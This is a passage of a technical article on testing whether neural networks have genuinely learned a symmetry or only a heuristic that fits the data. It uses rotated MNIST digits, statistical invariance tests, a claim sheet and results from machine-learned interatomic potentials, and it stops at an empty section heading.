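# How to tell whether a neural network has learned a symmetry or a heuristic that only fits the data

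## What it means for a network to learn a symmetry

In machine learning, a symmetry of a task is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when the camera moves a little to the left, and a molecule's energy doesn't depend on its orientation. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fits to examples. Trained networks often give the same answer for every version of an input that these changes produce. Sometimes this is because the network computes something the change cannot affect, and sometimes it is because training fitted each version separately, in which case the answers stop agreeing on inputs slightly beyond the training examples.

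The difference matters more in practice than it used to, because designers increasingly leave symmetry to training. DeepMind built symmetry into the architecture of AlphaFold 2, its predictor of protein structures, but not into that of AlphaFold 3. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several later scientific models that also leave symmetry to training. A model needs to be tested for a symmetry unless its design enforces that symmetry.

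### Groups, orbits and four turns of a digit

The running example uses handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images. Each digit may appear upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network should identify it in any of these positions. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the example leaves out the 9, as Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) did in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*.

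The four turns form a symmetry group, which is a set of transformations, closed under composition and inverses, that should leave the right answer unchanged or change it in a known way. A turn of 90 degrees followed by one of 180 makes a turn of 270, which is in the set, and a turn of 270 undoes a turn of 90. The turn by 0 degrees, which leaves the image alone, is the identity. These rules describe only how turns combine. The group's action is the rule for what each turn does to an image, that is, which pixel goes where. It has to be consistent with how the turns combine, so turning an image by h and then by g must give the same picture as turning it once by the combined turn gh.

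The orbit of an image x is the set of all versions that the group produces from it, {gx : g in G}. The orbit of a 7 is four pictures of the same 7.

Generators are a few transformations from which every other one in the group can be composed. The quarter turn alone generates all four turns, whereas repeating the half turn gives only 180 and 0 degrees. If a function is unchanged by the generators on every input, it is unchanged by the whole group. For example, let r be the quarter turn and suppose that a function f satisfies f(rx) = f(x) for every image x. Then f(r²x) = f(r(rx)) = f(rx) = f(x), and one more step covers r³. This argument requires the equality to hold for rotated images as well as upright ones. Comparing only upright digits with their quarter turns tests f(rx) = f(x) but not f(r(rx)) = f(rx), so f could still change under the half turn.

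Invariance means the output stays the same when the input is transformed: f(gx) = f(x). Equivariance means the output changes by a matching transformation: f(gx) = g′f(x). Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the output unchanged. A network that traces the outline of a digit should be equivariant, because the outline should turn when the digit does.

The matching transformation need not look like the original one. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use a standard image filter that responds to changes in brightness from left to right. After a half turn of the image, the filter's output turns too, but every value also flips its sign. Anyone who expected a plain turn would record a large error for a filter that is exactly equivariant to half turns. (It fails for quarter turns, which convert left-to-right changes into top-to-bottom ones.)

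A classifier's final output needs to be invariant, but its features can become invariant too early. Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that once features are invariant, later layers cannot detect whether they are in the right arrangement. For example, a 4 and a 7 both consist of a few straight strokes, so a layer that discards the direction of each stroke loses much of what distinguishes them.

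### Building the symmetry in, or training it in

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

Weight tying builds the symmetry into the architecture by sharing parameters. A familiar example is the convolutional network, which slides one small filter (a grid of weights) across the whole image, so that the same weights detect a stroke in every position. When the image shifts, the map of responses shifts with it, apart from effects at the edges. Cohen and Welling extended the idea to quarter turns and reflections by also applying turned and reflected copies of each filter. If a final step pools over these copies, for instance by taking the largest response, the classifier is invariant before training, whatever the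 values of its weights.

Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the examples. It works with any architecture and is easy to set up, but it doesn't constrain how the network gets the copies right. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this drawback with a convolutional network that learns rotation from augmented data and needs edge filters at many orientations, while a rotation-invariant design needs one.

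Augmentation doesn't guarantee that a network learns the symmetry either, as Schlesinger and colleagues stress. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) starts from a guarantee for an idealised case, in which the average output of an infinite ensemble of networks is exactly equivariant if its members train on augmented data. This result gives little information about any single trained network.

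### Three networks with the same answers

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The network could solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location, since the stars always appeared top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It scored well on new images of the same kind. When the researchers moved the shapes so that location no longer predicted the label, its accuracy fell to chance. The network had learned the location rule, which no test on images like the training set could have revealed.

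The same thing can happen with a symmetry. Suppose a dataset contains only 1s and 8s, in all four quarter-turn orientations and all written with the same pen, so every 8 has more ink than any 1. Three hypothetical networks each classify every image correctly.

Network A holds one template w for the digit 8, a grid of weights. It multiplies template and image pixel by pixel and adds up the products, written w·x. It does this for all four turns of the image and keeps the largest result:

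s(x) = max over g of w·(gx)

Suppose a network scores an image in each of its four quarter-turn rotations and classifies it as an 8 if the highest score is above a threshold. Rotating the image by a quarter turn only reorders the four scores, so the maximum cannot change. This holds for any image, whether it shows an 8, a shoe or television static.

Network B has four templates, one per orientation, which were fitted separately in training. It takes the largest of their four scores. If the templates are exact rotated copies of one another, B computes the same function as A. Cohen and Welling observe that in an ordinary convolutional network, a single feature map is not equivariant to rotation, but the stack of maps is if the filters are rotated copies. Separate detectors can therefore work, but nothing keeps B's templates exact copies of one another.

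Suppose the corner pixels are blank in every training image. A weight on a blank pixel multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the output during training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Changing this weight doesn't affect the error, so it stays at its random starting value unless training adds a separate penalty on large weights. Now suppose B's templates are identical to A's, except that the top-left weight in the 90-degree template is 5 instead of 0. A and B produce identical scores on every digit in the dataset. But a speck of ink in the top-left corner raises that template's score in B by up to 5, and when the image is turned, the speck moves to a corner where the weight is 0. B's output can therefore differ between two turns of the same picture.

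Network C adds up the ink and outputs 8 when the total exceeds a threshold. A quarter turn moves pixels without changing their sum, so C is perfectly invariant to it. But C mistakes any 1 written with a marker pen for an 8. Total ink is a weaker cue across all ten digits, but it still helps. In the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, guessing the digit whose average darkness is closest to the image's gets 2,225 of 10,000 test images right, slightly more than twice the rate of random guessing.

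B and C both use a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers on the available data but departs from the intended symmetry on some other input in the stated domain. B has too little symmetry when ink reaches a corner. C gives the same output however the pixels are reshuffled, even if the reshuffling turns a thick 1 into an 8. This excess symmetry is called false invariance, which means giving the same output for inputs whose right answers differ. Whether a rule counts as a heuristic depends on the stated domain, so B has no defect for someone who will only ever scan centred digits with clean margins.

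### Four claims that one sentence can hide

"The network has learned the rotation symmetry" can mean any of the following.

1. *Same label.* On images like the training data, the highest-scoring class is the same for x and gx.
2. *Same logits.* On images like the training data, the whole list of scores is the same: f(gx) = f(x).
3. *Same beyond the training data.* The equation f(gx) = f(x) also holds on inputs unlike those in training.
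4. *Same computation.* Inside the network, one process handles all four turns.

The claims about labels and logits, on familiar data or beyond it, concern symmetry in behaviour, meaning that the outputs obey the symmetry on a stated set of inputs. The claim about computation concerns symmetry in mechanism, meaning that the network uses the same internal computation for all members of an orbit rather than a separate rule for each.

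Equal logits guarantee equal labels, but the converse is false. Suppose an upright 1 gets a logit of 9 for "1" and 2 for "8", which softmax converts to 99.9 percent confidence. Upside down, the same digit gets 4.1 and 4.0, so the label is unchanged but confidence falls to about 52 percent. On rotated digits, Moskalev and colleagues found that a network trained with data augmentation was almost as accurate as a weight-tied one (94.0 against 94.6 percent), yet its logits changed a great deal between rotations. Invariant labels are enough for a sorting machine that only reads the label, but any system that ranks, averages or thresholds scores needs invariant logits. For example, a system that sends every answer below 90 percent confidence to a human would treat the same envelope differently depending on how it lay in the tray.

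The claim about unfamiliar inputs depends on how the test set was drawn. In the standard terms, which Geirhos and colleagues use, an i.i.d. test set comes from the same distribution as the training set, usually by a random split, and an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test set differs systematically from the training set. New handwritten digits in the same four rotations are i.i.d. Pictures of shoes are o.o.d., and so is a 5 in a rotation that was left out of its training examples. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) found that accuracy on such left-out rotations was far lower than on the ordinary test set.

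Evidence on whether learned invariance carries over beyond the training data is mixed. Moskalev and colleagues saw it deteriorate quickly as they blended digits into pictures of clothing. Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested networks on three-dimensional point clouds and found that small Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) stayed roughly invariant to shifts, rotations and rescalings larger than any in training. On the same test, a simpler architecture, DeepSets, dropped almost to guessing under larger shifts. These findings can all be true, because the blending experiment changed the objects and kept the transformations, the point-cloud experiment did the opposite, and the networks also differed. Neither result can safely be assumed to hold for another network. Yet people rely on learned invariance carrying over when they deploy a model where inputs will drift, or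 add a new class without augmenting it.

Even perfect agreement of outputs on every possible input would not settle the claim about computation, because B with flawless copies matches A everywhere. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Braun and colleagues that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different internal geometry, or different functions with the same geometry. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network that outputs an image of a symmetrical skull, although its twelve underlying layers seem never to encode the two halves as symmetric. The symmetry appears only at the output layer. This single example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

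Some networks do appear to learn a symmetry. A Transformer compares the points of its input in pairs, and the natural way to compare two points is their inner product, which depends only on their distances from the origin and the angle between them. Rotating the shape about the origin changes none of these. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that the table of comparisons in their rotation-trained network barely changed as they rotated the shape, which suggests that the network uses the same computation for every orientation. They left the interventions that would test whether this causes the invariance to later work.

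People need the claim about computation to reason from one orientation to the others. For example, repairing a fault in how A reads upright 4s also fixes how it reads 4s lying on their side, because A uses one template for both. A similar repair in B may not carry over to other orientations. Proofs that try to cover a whole orbit with one argument also need the claim, as in work on small networks trained on group multiplication.

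High test accuracy supports only the claim about labels. The correct label is the same across an orbit, so a network that classifies all four turns correctly must give them the same label. The test set has to include all four turns to show this, and even then accuracy can overstate the share of orbits that are fully correct. At 94 percent accuracy, that share can range from 76 percent, if each error falls in a different orbit, to 94 percent, if the errors fill whole orbits. Accuracy also depends only on which logit is largest. Finally, an i.i.d. test set of clean digits contains no speck in the corner and no 1 in marker pen, and A, B and C all score 100 percent on it.

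## Checking that the symmetry is real and writing down the claim

The first step, before measuring the network, is to check whether the symmetry holds in the task and the data. When a network gives different labels to two rotations of the same digit, at least one label is wrong if rotation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Otherwise, both may be correct.

### Where a plausible symmetry fails

A ten-digit classifier that labels an upside-down 6 as a 9 is correct, but a test based on half-turn symmetry will count this as an error. The running example avoids this conflict by dropping the 9s, so its claim covers only mail without 9s.

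Sometimes the labels are symmetric under only part of the proposed group. In plain block capitals, an N becomes a Z after a quarter turn and an N again after a half turn. A network that sorts Ns from Zs should therefore keep its answer under turns by 0 and 180 degrees and change it under turns by 90 and 270 degrees. The turns by 0 and 180 degrees form a subgroup (a part of a group that is itself a group). *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that recovers such a subgroup from labelled data. The algorithm needs a known finite group to search in, inputs spread over the whole input space, and labels that follow an exactly symmetric function plus noise. Its running time grows as the subgroup becomes a smaller fraction of the group.

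A symmetry can also hold for only part of the domain. Mirroring a chess position left to right usually preserves who is winning, but it moves the king from its home square to the one beside it, where castling is illegal. The symmetry is exact only when neither side can still castle. A chess network that evaluates a position and its mirror image differently may have taken castling into account.

Software can apply the transformation inexactly. A quarter turn moves every pixel onto another pixel, but an eighth turn lands between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. The common bilinear rule sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. If a black image with a single white pixel beside the centre is turned by 45 degrees twice using this rule, the brightest pixel ends up with 38 percent of the original brightness, whereas one quarter turn preserves all of it. Two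 eighth turns no longer equal a quarter turn, so these operations don't form a group action. A network whose output changes because of the blur may still handle rotation correctly.

Finally, the reference answers may be slightly asymmetric. In materials science, they often come from quantum-mechanical calculations. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, point out that many programs for these calculations use a fixed spatial grid, which slightly breaks rotation and translation symmetry. Such answers cannot settle a discrepancy smaller than the asymmetry the grid introduces.

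### Testing the data for a symmetry

When the rules of the task don't settle whether a symmetry is real, data can sometimes refute it. In *Asking ‘which is real?’ to refute symmetries*, Tombs and Lester (2021) apply a randomly chosen transformation to each real data point x to get a fake x′, then train a model to pick out the real one. If the data have the symmetry, no model can do better than chance.

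The model learns one function ζ, which gives a score to any data point, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that x is the real one:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ζ(x) − ζ(x′))))

On n fresh pairs, the test statistic is the average log-likelihood ratio between the model and the coin:

Q = (1/n) Σ log pᵢ − log ½

Perfect guessing gives Q = log 2, about 0.69, and Q has no lower limit. A value clearly above zero on data the model didn't train on refutes the symmetry.

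Tombs and Lester's main example is an imaginary cylindrical particle detector, with 5,000 points for training and 5,000 for testing. The candidate symmetry is rotation about the cylinder's axis. The detector has gaps, and some of its panels miss 90 percent of particles, so even symmetric physics would produce asymmetric records. To account for this, they apply the same losses to the fakes. A fake that lands in a gap never survives, and one that lands on a weak panel survives one time in ten. They found Q = 0.19 ± 0.01, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 60 percent for the real point. Part of the asymmetry came from a hole in one panel that they had deliberately left out of the list of gaps. Adding the hole to the list lowered Q. A positive result therefore shows that the records are asymmetric given the stated losses, but not whether the physics or the equipment is responsible.

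The method assumes that the losses are known, that going from x to x′ is as likely as going from x′ to x, and that the test data are independent of the training data. On images, it can also wrongly reject a rotation symmetry that the data have, because interpolation blurs the fake images and a model can use the blur to identify them.

Failing to beat the coin proves much less. In a second example, where the data did obey the symmetry, Q was −0.003 ± 0.001, slightly negative because the learned scores were never exactly flat. A weak learner would get a similar result on asymmetric data. Data can be asymmetric in endlessly many ways, and each trained model tests for only some of them. The choice of fakes also matters. A test that uses only half turns would never reveal the difference between an N and a Z.

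Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, avoid training a model. They use a kernel, a fixed function K that scores how similar two data points are, and ask whether the data resemble their transformed copies as much as they resemble each other. For a transformation g and two independent data points x and x′, the squared distance between the original and transformed distributions is

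D²(g) = 2·E[K(x, x′)] − 2·E[K(x, gx′)]

where E denotes the average. The formula requires a kernel whose score stays the same when both points undergo the same transformation. The test estimates D² from the sample and rejects the symmetry if any estimate exceeds a threshold.

Testing only the generators is enough, and it saves a lot of work for large groups, but small departures from symmetry can add up. If a quarter turn shifts the distribution by a distance d, a half turn may shift it by 2d, which makes the squared distance four times as large. Soleymani and colleagues lower the threshold to allow for the longest chain of generators that any element needs, and the required sample grows with the fourth power of that length. For quarter turns the longest chain is two. With a Gaussian kernel and a 95 percent guarantee, their bound still requires roughly 610,000 images, almost nine times the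 size of MNIST, to detect a squared distance of 0.2 on a scale that cannot exceed 2. The bound covers the worst case, and real data may need far fewer images.

The test can instead average over random group elements. Finding the worst transformation is computationally intractable in general, but Soleymani and colleagues prove that the worst distance is at most four times the average. Both versions assume independent samples and a compact group, such as rotations but not shifts along an infinite line. If the estimates stay below the threshold, we can conclude only that there isn't enough evidence to reject the symmetry.

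A bigger problem for testing a classifier is that both methods, as described so far, examine the distribution of the inputs, while the claim about the network concerns the correct label for each input. Ordinary MNIST digits are upright, so either test should easily reject rotation symmetry, even though a rotated 7 is still a 7. The opposite error can occur with a dataset containing equal numbers of block-capital Ns and Zs. A quarter turn changes each N into a Z and each Z into an N, so the dataset looks the same but every label changes.

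If the inputs pass on their own, one remedy is to repeat the guessing game with labels attached. A quarter turn changes an N into a Z that is still labelled "N", and the model should immediately detect that this example is fake. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) directly tests whether the distribution of the label given the input has the symmetry, with a controlled rate of false alarms, and applies the method to two problems in particle physics.

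### The claim sheet

Once the symmetry has passed these checks, the claim about the network should be written down in enough detail that a test could refute it. Suppose a post office wants to read single digits from envelopes that may be in any of four orientations, and sends every reading below 90 percent confidence to a clerk. Its written claim might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the rotated digits |
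|---|---|
| Group | Turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, generated by the quarter turn |
| Action | The pixel in row i, column j moves to row 29 − j, column i, with no interpolation |
| Domain | 28-by-28 grey scans of one handwritten digit from 0 to 8, in any pen, with stray specks of ink allowed anywhere |
| Output compared | The probabilities of all nine classes |
| Tolerance | In at least 999 of 1,000 orbits, the label is the same in all four turns and no probability moves by more than 0.02 |

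The domain is probably the entry that people most often leave vague, and it determines which failures count. If the domain allows specks, every orbit in which a speck makes the network fail counts towards the one failure in 1,000 that the sheet permits. Shoes and 9s are outside the domain, so odd behaviour on them doesn't count.

The sheet also needs the rival heuristics: rules that would fit the same training data, each with an input that exposes it.

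| Rival rule | Input that exposes it | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Four separately fitted templates for each digit | An 8 with a speck in a corner that was blank throughout training | Its probabilities change between turns |
| Total ink decides between similar digits | A 3 in marker pen | It answers 8 in all four turns |
| A separate rule for each writing style and turn | A 7 with a crossbar, upside down, when training showed that style only upright | It misreads that one turn |
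| A faint scanner line shows which edge is the foot of the digit | An envelope turned under the scanner, so that the digit turns and the line stays | It reads the digit as if it were upright |

The ink rule would pass any test that only compares turned copies of an image, because its fault is a false invariance. The scanner rule would also pass if the tester turned finished scans in software, because the line would turn with the digit. Its fault shows up only when someone turns the envelope before scanning it, so the post office should check that the action written on its sheet matches what happens to its mail.

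### How much asymmetry is acceptable

The tolerance is 0.02 because of the clerk. If an envelope's confidence varies by no more than 0.02, it can cross the 90 percent line only if all its readings lie between 88 and 92 percent. If one envelope in 200 falls in that band, the post office knows that orientation can move at most roughly one envelope in 200 across the line. A machine that uses only the label could tolerate far larger changes in confidence.

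Research on simulating atoms shows in detail how much a network's use matters. Molecular dynamics moves atoms in tiny time steps according to the forces between them. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that predicts the energy and forces from the atoms' positions and elements. Rotating the whole structure should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) studied the Point Edge Transformer (PET), whose design guarantees the symmetries for shifting and relabelling atoms but relies on data augmentation for rotation. They trained it on 1,593 configurations of bulk water and compared its raw predictions with its predictions averaged over a grid of rotations.

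The model did worst on a single water molecule in empty space, which is far from its training data. The average symmetry error in the forces was 12 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), compared with 1.2 meV/Å in liquid water. No torque acts on an isolated molecule, so its angular momentum should stay constant. In the simulation, the direction of the angular momentum slowly circled because the model's asymmetry acted as a small false torque. The molecule was also slightly more likely to be in some orientations than others.

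The error had no visible effect in liquid water. Langer and colleagues simulated 512 molecules for a nanosecond at room temperature and found no preferred direction, and the molecules' spacing, relative orientations and diffusion were essentially the same with and without averaging. The asymmetry didn't matter for ice either, because the energies of the candidate structures differ by about 0.3 meV per molecule and the error in comparing them was only about 0.02 meV. So the network is good enough for studying diffusion in water but unsuitable, at least without averaging, for calculating the exact rotation of a lone molecule.

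An error that is always in the same direction needs a stricter tolerance than a random error of the same size. Langer and colleagues also tried rotating the water at random before every evaluation. This turned a consistent bias into noise, and a mild thermostat (a routine that holds the simulated temperature steady) compensated for the noise. They studied only one architecture and one substance, though, and they warn that no amount of testing can rule out rare inputs that produce grossly unphysical results.

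Bigi and colleagues scaled PET up to 730 million parameters and used it on crystals, where a tiny asymmetry sometimes had a large effect. Titanium has a cubic form that is stable only at high temperature. In a calculation without heat, an exactly symmetric model predicts zero net force on every atom, because the forces from its neighbors cancel, so the crystal stays in this unstable arrangement. PET's slight asymmetry pushed the crystal into a different structure, and averaging over rotations only delayed the change. This may even help in a search for stable materials, but it ruins a study of the cubic form. In titanium's stable hexagonal form, the distortion was slight and the vibrations hardly changed.

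They then let 256,963 crystals settle into low-energy positions and used software to check whether each had kept its original symmetry. The result depended heavily on the software's threshold.

| How the model obtains forces | Symmetry kept, threshold 0.01 Å | Symmetry kept, threshold 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| From the slope of its predicted energy | 70% | 88% |
| As a direct output | 16% | 81% |

With direct forces, most of the apparent losses at the strict threshold were distortions too small to detect at the loose one. They still matter for an automated workflow that uses the detected symmetry to choose its next calculation. Averaging over rotations raised the 16 percent to 77 percent.

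Direct forces have a separate problem, which is that they aren't guaranteed to conserve energy. *How simple can you go?* (Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with neither rotation symmetry nor energy conservation built in. It did well on standard benchmarks, but its simulations of larger structures gained energy without limit. This serious failure shouldn't be blamed on the missing rotation symmetry, because the model also lacked energy conservation. PET, which has no built-in rotation symmetry either but takes its forces from the energy, ran stably for nanoseconds.

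If the consequences are hard to trace, a fallback is to compare the symmetry error with the model's total error. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, did this for another version of PET and found median ratios of 10 percent for energies, 31 percent for direct forces and 26 percent for stresses. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, report that imperfect symmetry accounted for at most 2 percent of the loss on held-out data after 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. The two results are closer than they look, because 2 percent of a squared loss corresponds to about 14 percent of the error (√0.02 ≈ 0.14).

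Even when the ratio is small, the symmetry error can matter on individual inputs. Domina and colleagues also examined a network that labels points along particle tracks, and rotating the event changed the labels of a few segments, mostly where the classification was already unreliable. In another experiment, standard PET failed to learn a complicated feature of electron densities and moved towards predicting zero everywhere. This reduced its symmetry error, because rotation doesn't change a prediction of zero everywhere. A claim sheet therefore needs to state a minimum accuracy as well as a tolerance.

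## Conditions under which a heuristic can be proved wrong

An exact claim of invariance covers every input in its domain, so it is refuted by a single pair of inputs x and gx in that domain for which f(gx) ≠ f(x). The claim on the post office's sheet is weaker, because it allows small changes in probability and one bad orbit in 1,000. Refuting it requires a sample of orbits large enough to show that the failure rate exceeds 0.1 percent.

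Rounding can produce a false counterexample. Computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.6. Network C, which adds up the ink, is exactly invariant in theory, but rotating the image may change the last digit of its total. Even an "exact" claim therefore needs a tolerance the size of the rounding error.

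Agreement on tested images never proves that a function is invariant on an infinite domain. Suppose a tester has compared the function's outputs for ten million pairs of images, each an image and its quarter turn, and found that they match in every pair. Let z be an image that the tester never used and that looks different after a quarter turn. Changing the output at z alone gives a function that passes the same comparisons but isn't invariant. If the function has to be continuous, the change can cover a region around z that is too small to contain any tested image. The argument also works for 28-by-28 scans with 256 grey levels, which form a finite domain of about 10^1888 images. It fails only when the tester can run every input, as with a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 and has just 12,769 possible inputs. For larger domains, a proof has to use the weights as well as the outputs,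 as compact proofs do.

### Counting errors without labels

If the right label is the same across an orbit, disagreement between rotated copies also reveals errors. Suppose a network labels the four rotations of a digit 7, 7, 7 and 1. At most three of these answers can be correct, so at least one is wrong, whatever the digit is. In general, if the most common answer makes up a fraction m of the answers on an orbit, at least a fraction 1 − m of them are wrong. Averaging 1 − m over all orbits gives a lower bound on the error rate.

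Here is the calculation for a network tested on digits in four equally common orientations.

| Answers within the orbit | Share of orbits | Fewest wrong answers | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 80% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Split 3 to 1 | 15% | 1 of 4 | 3.75% |
| Split 2 to 2 | 5% | 2 of 4 | 2.5% |

At least 6.25 percent of the answers are wrong. The outputs alone can't establish a higher minimum, because if the most common answer in every orbit is right, exactly 6.25 percent are wrong. The true error rate could be far higher, since a network that answers 3 to every input gives the same answer throughout each orbit and so has a bound of zero, however many of its answers are wrong.

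The bound doesn't show which answers are wrong either. In a 3-to-1 split, the minority answer may be the only correct one, in which case replacing all four with the majority answer would raise the number of errors from three to four.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove this result with the roles of the model and the true label reversed. They show that if a model is exactly invariant but the true label varies within an orbit, the model's error rate on that orbit must be at least as large as the share of inputs outside the majority label. The proof still works when the model varies and the true label is invariant. It also covers orientations that aren't equally common, by weighting each answer by how often its orientation occurs. Suppose 90 percent of the mail arrives upright, and a network gives each digit one label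 when it is upright and a different label in the other three orientations. At least 25 percent of its answers would be wrong if all four orientations were equally common, but the guaranteed error is only 10 percent at the frequencies found in the mail.

A lower bound on a network's error can be wrong if its assumption about the labels is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a network with built-in invariance to quarter turns and reflections on printed digits. A half turn exchanges 6s and 9s, so the theory predicted an error rate of at least 10 percent. The network's error rate was only 7.5 percent, which they attribute to fonts in which an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6. The label-free bound can go wrong for the same reason. If the ten digits are equally common, a tester who assumes that half turns preserve the label will conclude that at least 10 percent of a perfect classifier's answers are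 wrong.

### What asymmetry costs in squared error

When the output is a number, such as an energy, the corresponding result is exact. Its main ingredient is the orbit average, the function obtained by averaging the network's outputs over each orbit. For a finite group of |G| transformations, it is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx)

The remainder is whatever the average leaves out, f(x) − f̄(x). A function is invariant exactly when its remainder is zero.

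Let t be the right answer for every member of an orbit. Each output misses t by the sum of two amounts, f̄(x) − t and f(gx) − f̄(x). Squaring this sum and averaging over the orbit produces a cross term, which vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero. That leaves

mean of (f(gx) − t)² = (f̄(x) − t)² + mean of (f(gx) − f̄(x))²

The term on the left is the network's squared error on the orbit, and the first term on the right is the squared error of its orbit average. Averaging over all orbits shows that the network's expected squared error exceeds that of its orbit average by exactly the mean square of the remainder.

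*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves this for all compact groups and extends it to equivariance. The proof assumes that the right answer has the symmetry, that the input distribution is invariant (so all four turns of a digit are equally common), and that any noise in the measured answers averages to zero and is independent of the input. Compactness is a mild condition. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) notes that it holds for every finite group, for rotations and for shifts within a bounded image.

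For example, suppose a network's outputs for the four rotations of an image are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The orbit average is 1.0 and the remainders are 0, 0.2, −0.2 and 0, with a mean square of 0.08/4 = 0.02. If the right answer is 1.0, the network's only error is its asymmetry, and averaging removes it. If the right answer is 3.0, averaging only reduces the mean squared error from 4.02 to 4.00, so the orbit average is invariant but still badly wrong. Elesedy and Zaidi show that the orbit average is the closest invariant function to f in mean square, so it keeps any mistake that the network makes on the orbit as a whole.

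The result gives a reason to average a trained network's outputs over the group before using them, since this can't increase the expected squared error under the stated assumptions. Averaging can increase the error when the input distribution isn't invariant. Suppose 90 percent of images are upright, the right answer is always 1, and the network outputs 1 for upright images and 0 for the other three orientations. Its mean squared error is 0.1. The orbit average is 0.25 in every orientation, so averaging raises the error to 0.75² ≈ 0.56, more than five times as large. A lower bound still holds if the average is weighted by how common each orientation is. Wang and colleagues' regression theorem, again with model and truth exchanged, implies that the mean squared error is at least the weighted variance of the outputs within the orbit, which here is 0.09.

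Accuracy doesn't follow the squared-error formula. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 in three turns and 0.01 in the fourth. Three of its four labels are right. Averaging over the four turns gives the correct class a probability of 0.385, so the averaged network gets all four wrong.

Elesedy and Zaidi also calculate how large a remainder ordinary training leaves in the simplest case, linear regression on Gaussian inputs with a truly invariant target. With n training examples and d input numbers, where n is greater than d + 1, the expected cost of asymmetry is

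σ² · a / (n − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training answers and a is the number of independent ways in which a linear function can break the symmetry. A 28-by-28 grid has d = 784. A linear function that is invariant to quarter turns must give equal weight to the four pixels that turn into one another, which leaves 196 free weights, so a = 784 − 196 = 588. The cost is about 2.7σ² with 1,000 examples and 0.01σ² with 60,000. More data shrinks the asymmetry without removing it. In this setting, a strict test of exact invariance would refute a model whose asymmetry costs almost nothing.

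### From generators to the whole group

A network is exactly invariant under a symmetry group if applying any of the group's generators to an input never changes the output. A real network usually fails this condition on some inputs, and the failures can add up when several generators are applied in sequence.

If each generator changes the network's label on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and the input distribution is invariant under the generators, then a composition g of k generators changes the label on at most a fraction kε. Suppose the generators are applied one at a time to a random input x. The labels of x and gx can differ only if at least one of the k steps changes the label. By invariance, the input to each step has the same distribution as x, so each step changes the label with probability at most ε, and the probability that at least one does is at most kε.

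For the digits, if a quarter turn changes 1 percent of labels, a half turn changes at most 2 percent. A 270-degree turn also changes 1 percent, because it is the same as a quarter turn backwards and so compares the same pairs of images in the opposite order. At most 2 percent of orbits contain any disagreement. When the four rotations of an image are placed in a circle, an orbit that isn't unanimous has at least two places where neighbouring labels differ, and the average number of such places per orbit is 4ε, or 0.04.

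The same argument works for a tolerance. If no quarter turn changes a probability by more than 0.01, then no half turn changes it by more than 0.02, which is the limit on the claim sheet.

For large groups, the choice of generators can determine whether the bound is useful. Suppose a network's answer shouldn't depend on the order of ten objects. Swaps of neighbours generate every ordering, but a complete reversal takes 45 of them, so a 1 percent failure rate per swap allows a failure rate of up to 45 percent. If the tester instead checks swaps of any two objects, every reordering takes at most nine swaps, so the bound is 9 percent.

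The bound can fail when the input distribution isn't invariant. Suppose 97 percent of the images in a test set are upright, and 1 percent each are turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A network labels every digit correctly when it is upright or turned by 90 degrees, but gives it the same wrong label at 180 and 270 degrees. A quarter turn changes the label only for images that start at 90 or 270 degrees, which are 2 percent of the set. According to the formula, a half turn should then change at most 4 percent of labels, but it changes all of them.

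Rotating each test image by a group element chosen uniformly at random solves this problem, because it makes the test distribution invariant. The measured rate then applies to randomly oriented digits. A quarter of these are upright, so the rate among upright digits could be up to four times as high. This method doesn't work for shifts along an infinite line, because they have no uniform distribution.

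### Testing a rule of composition

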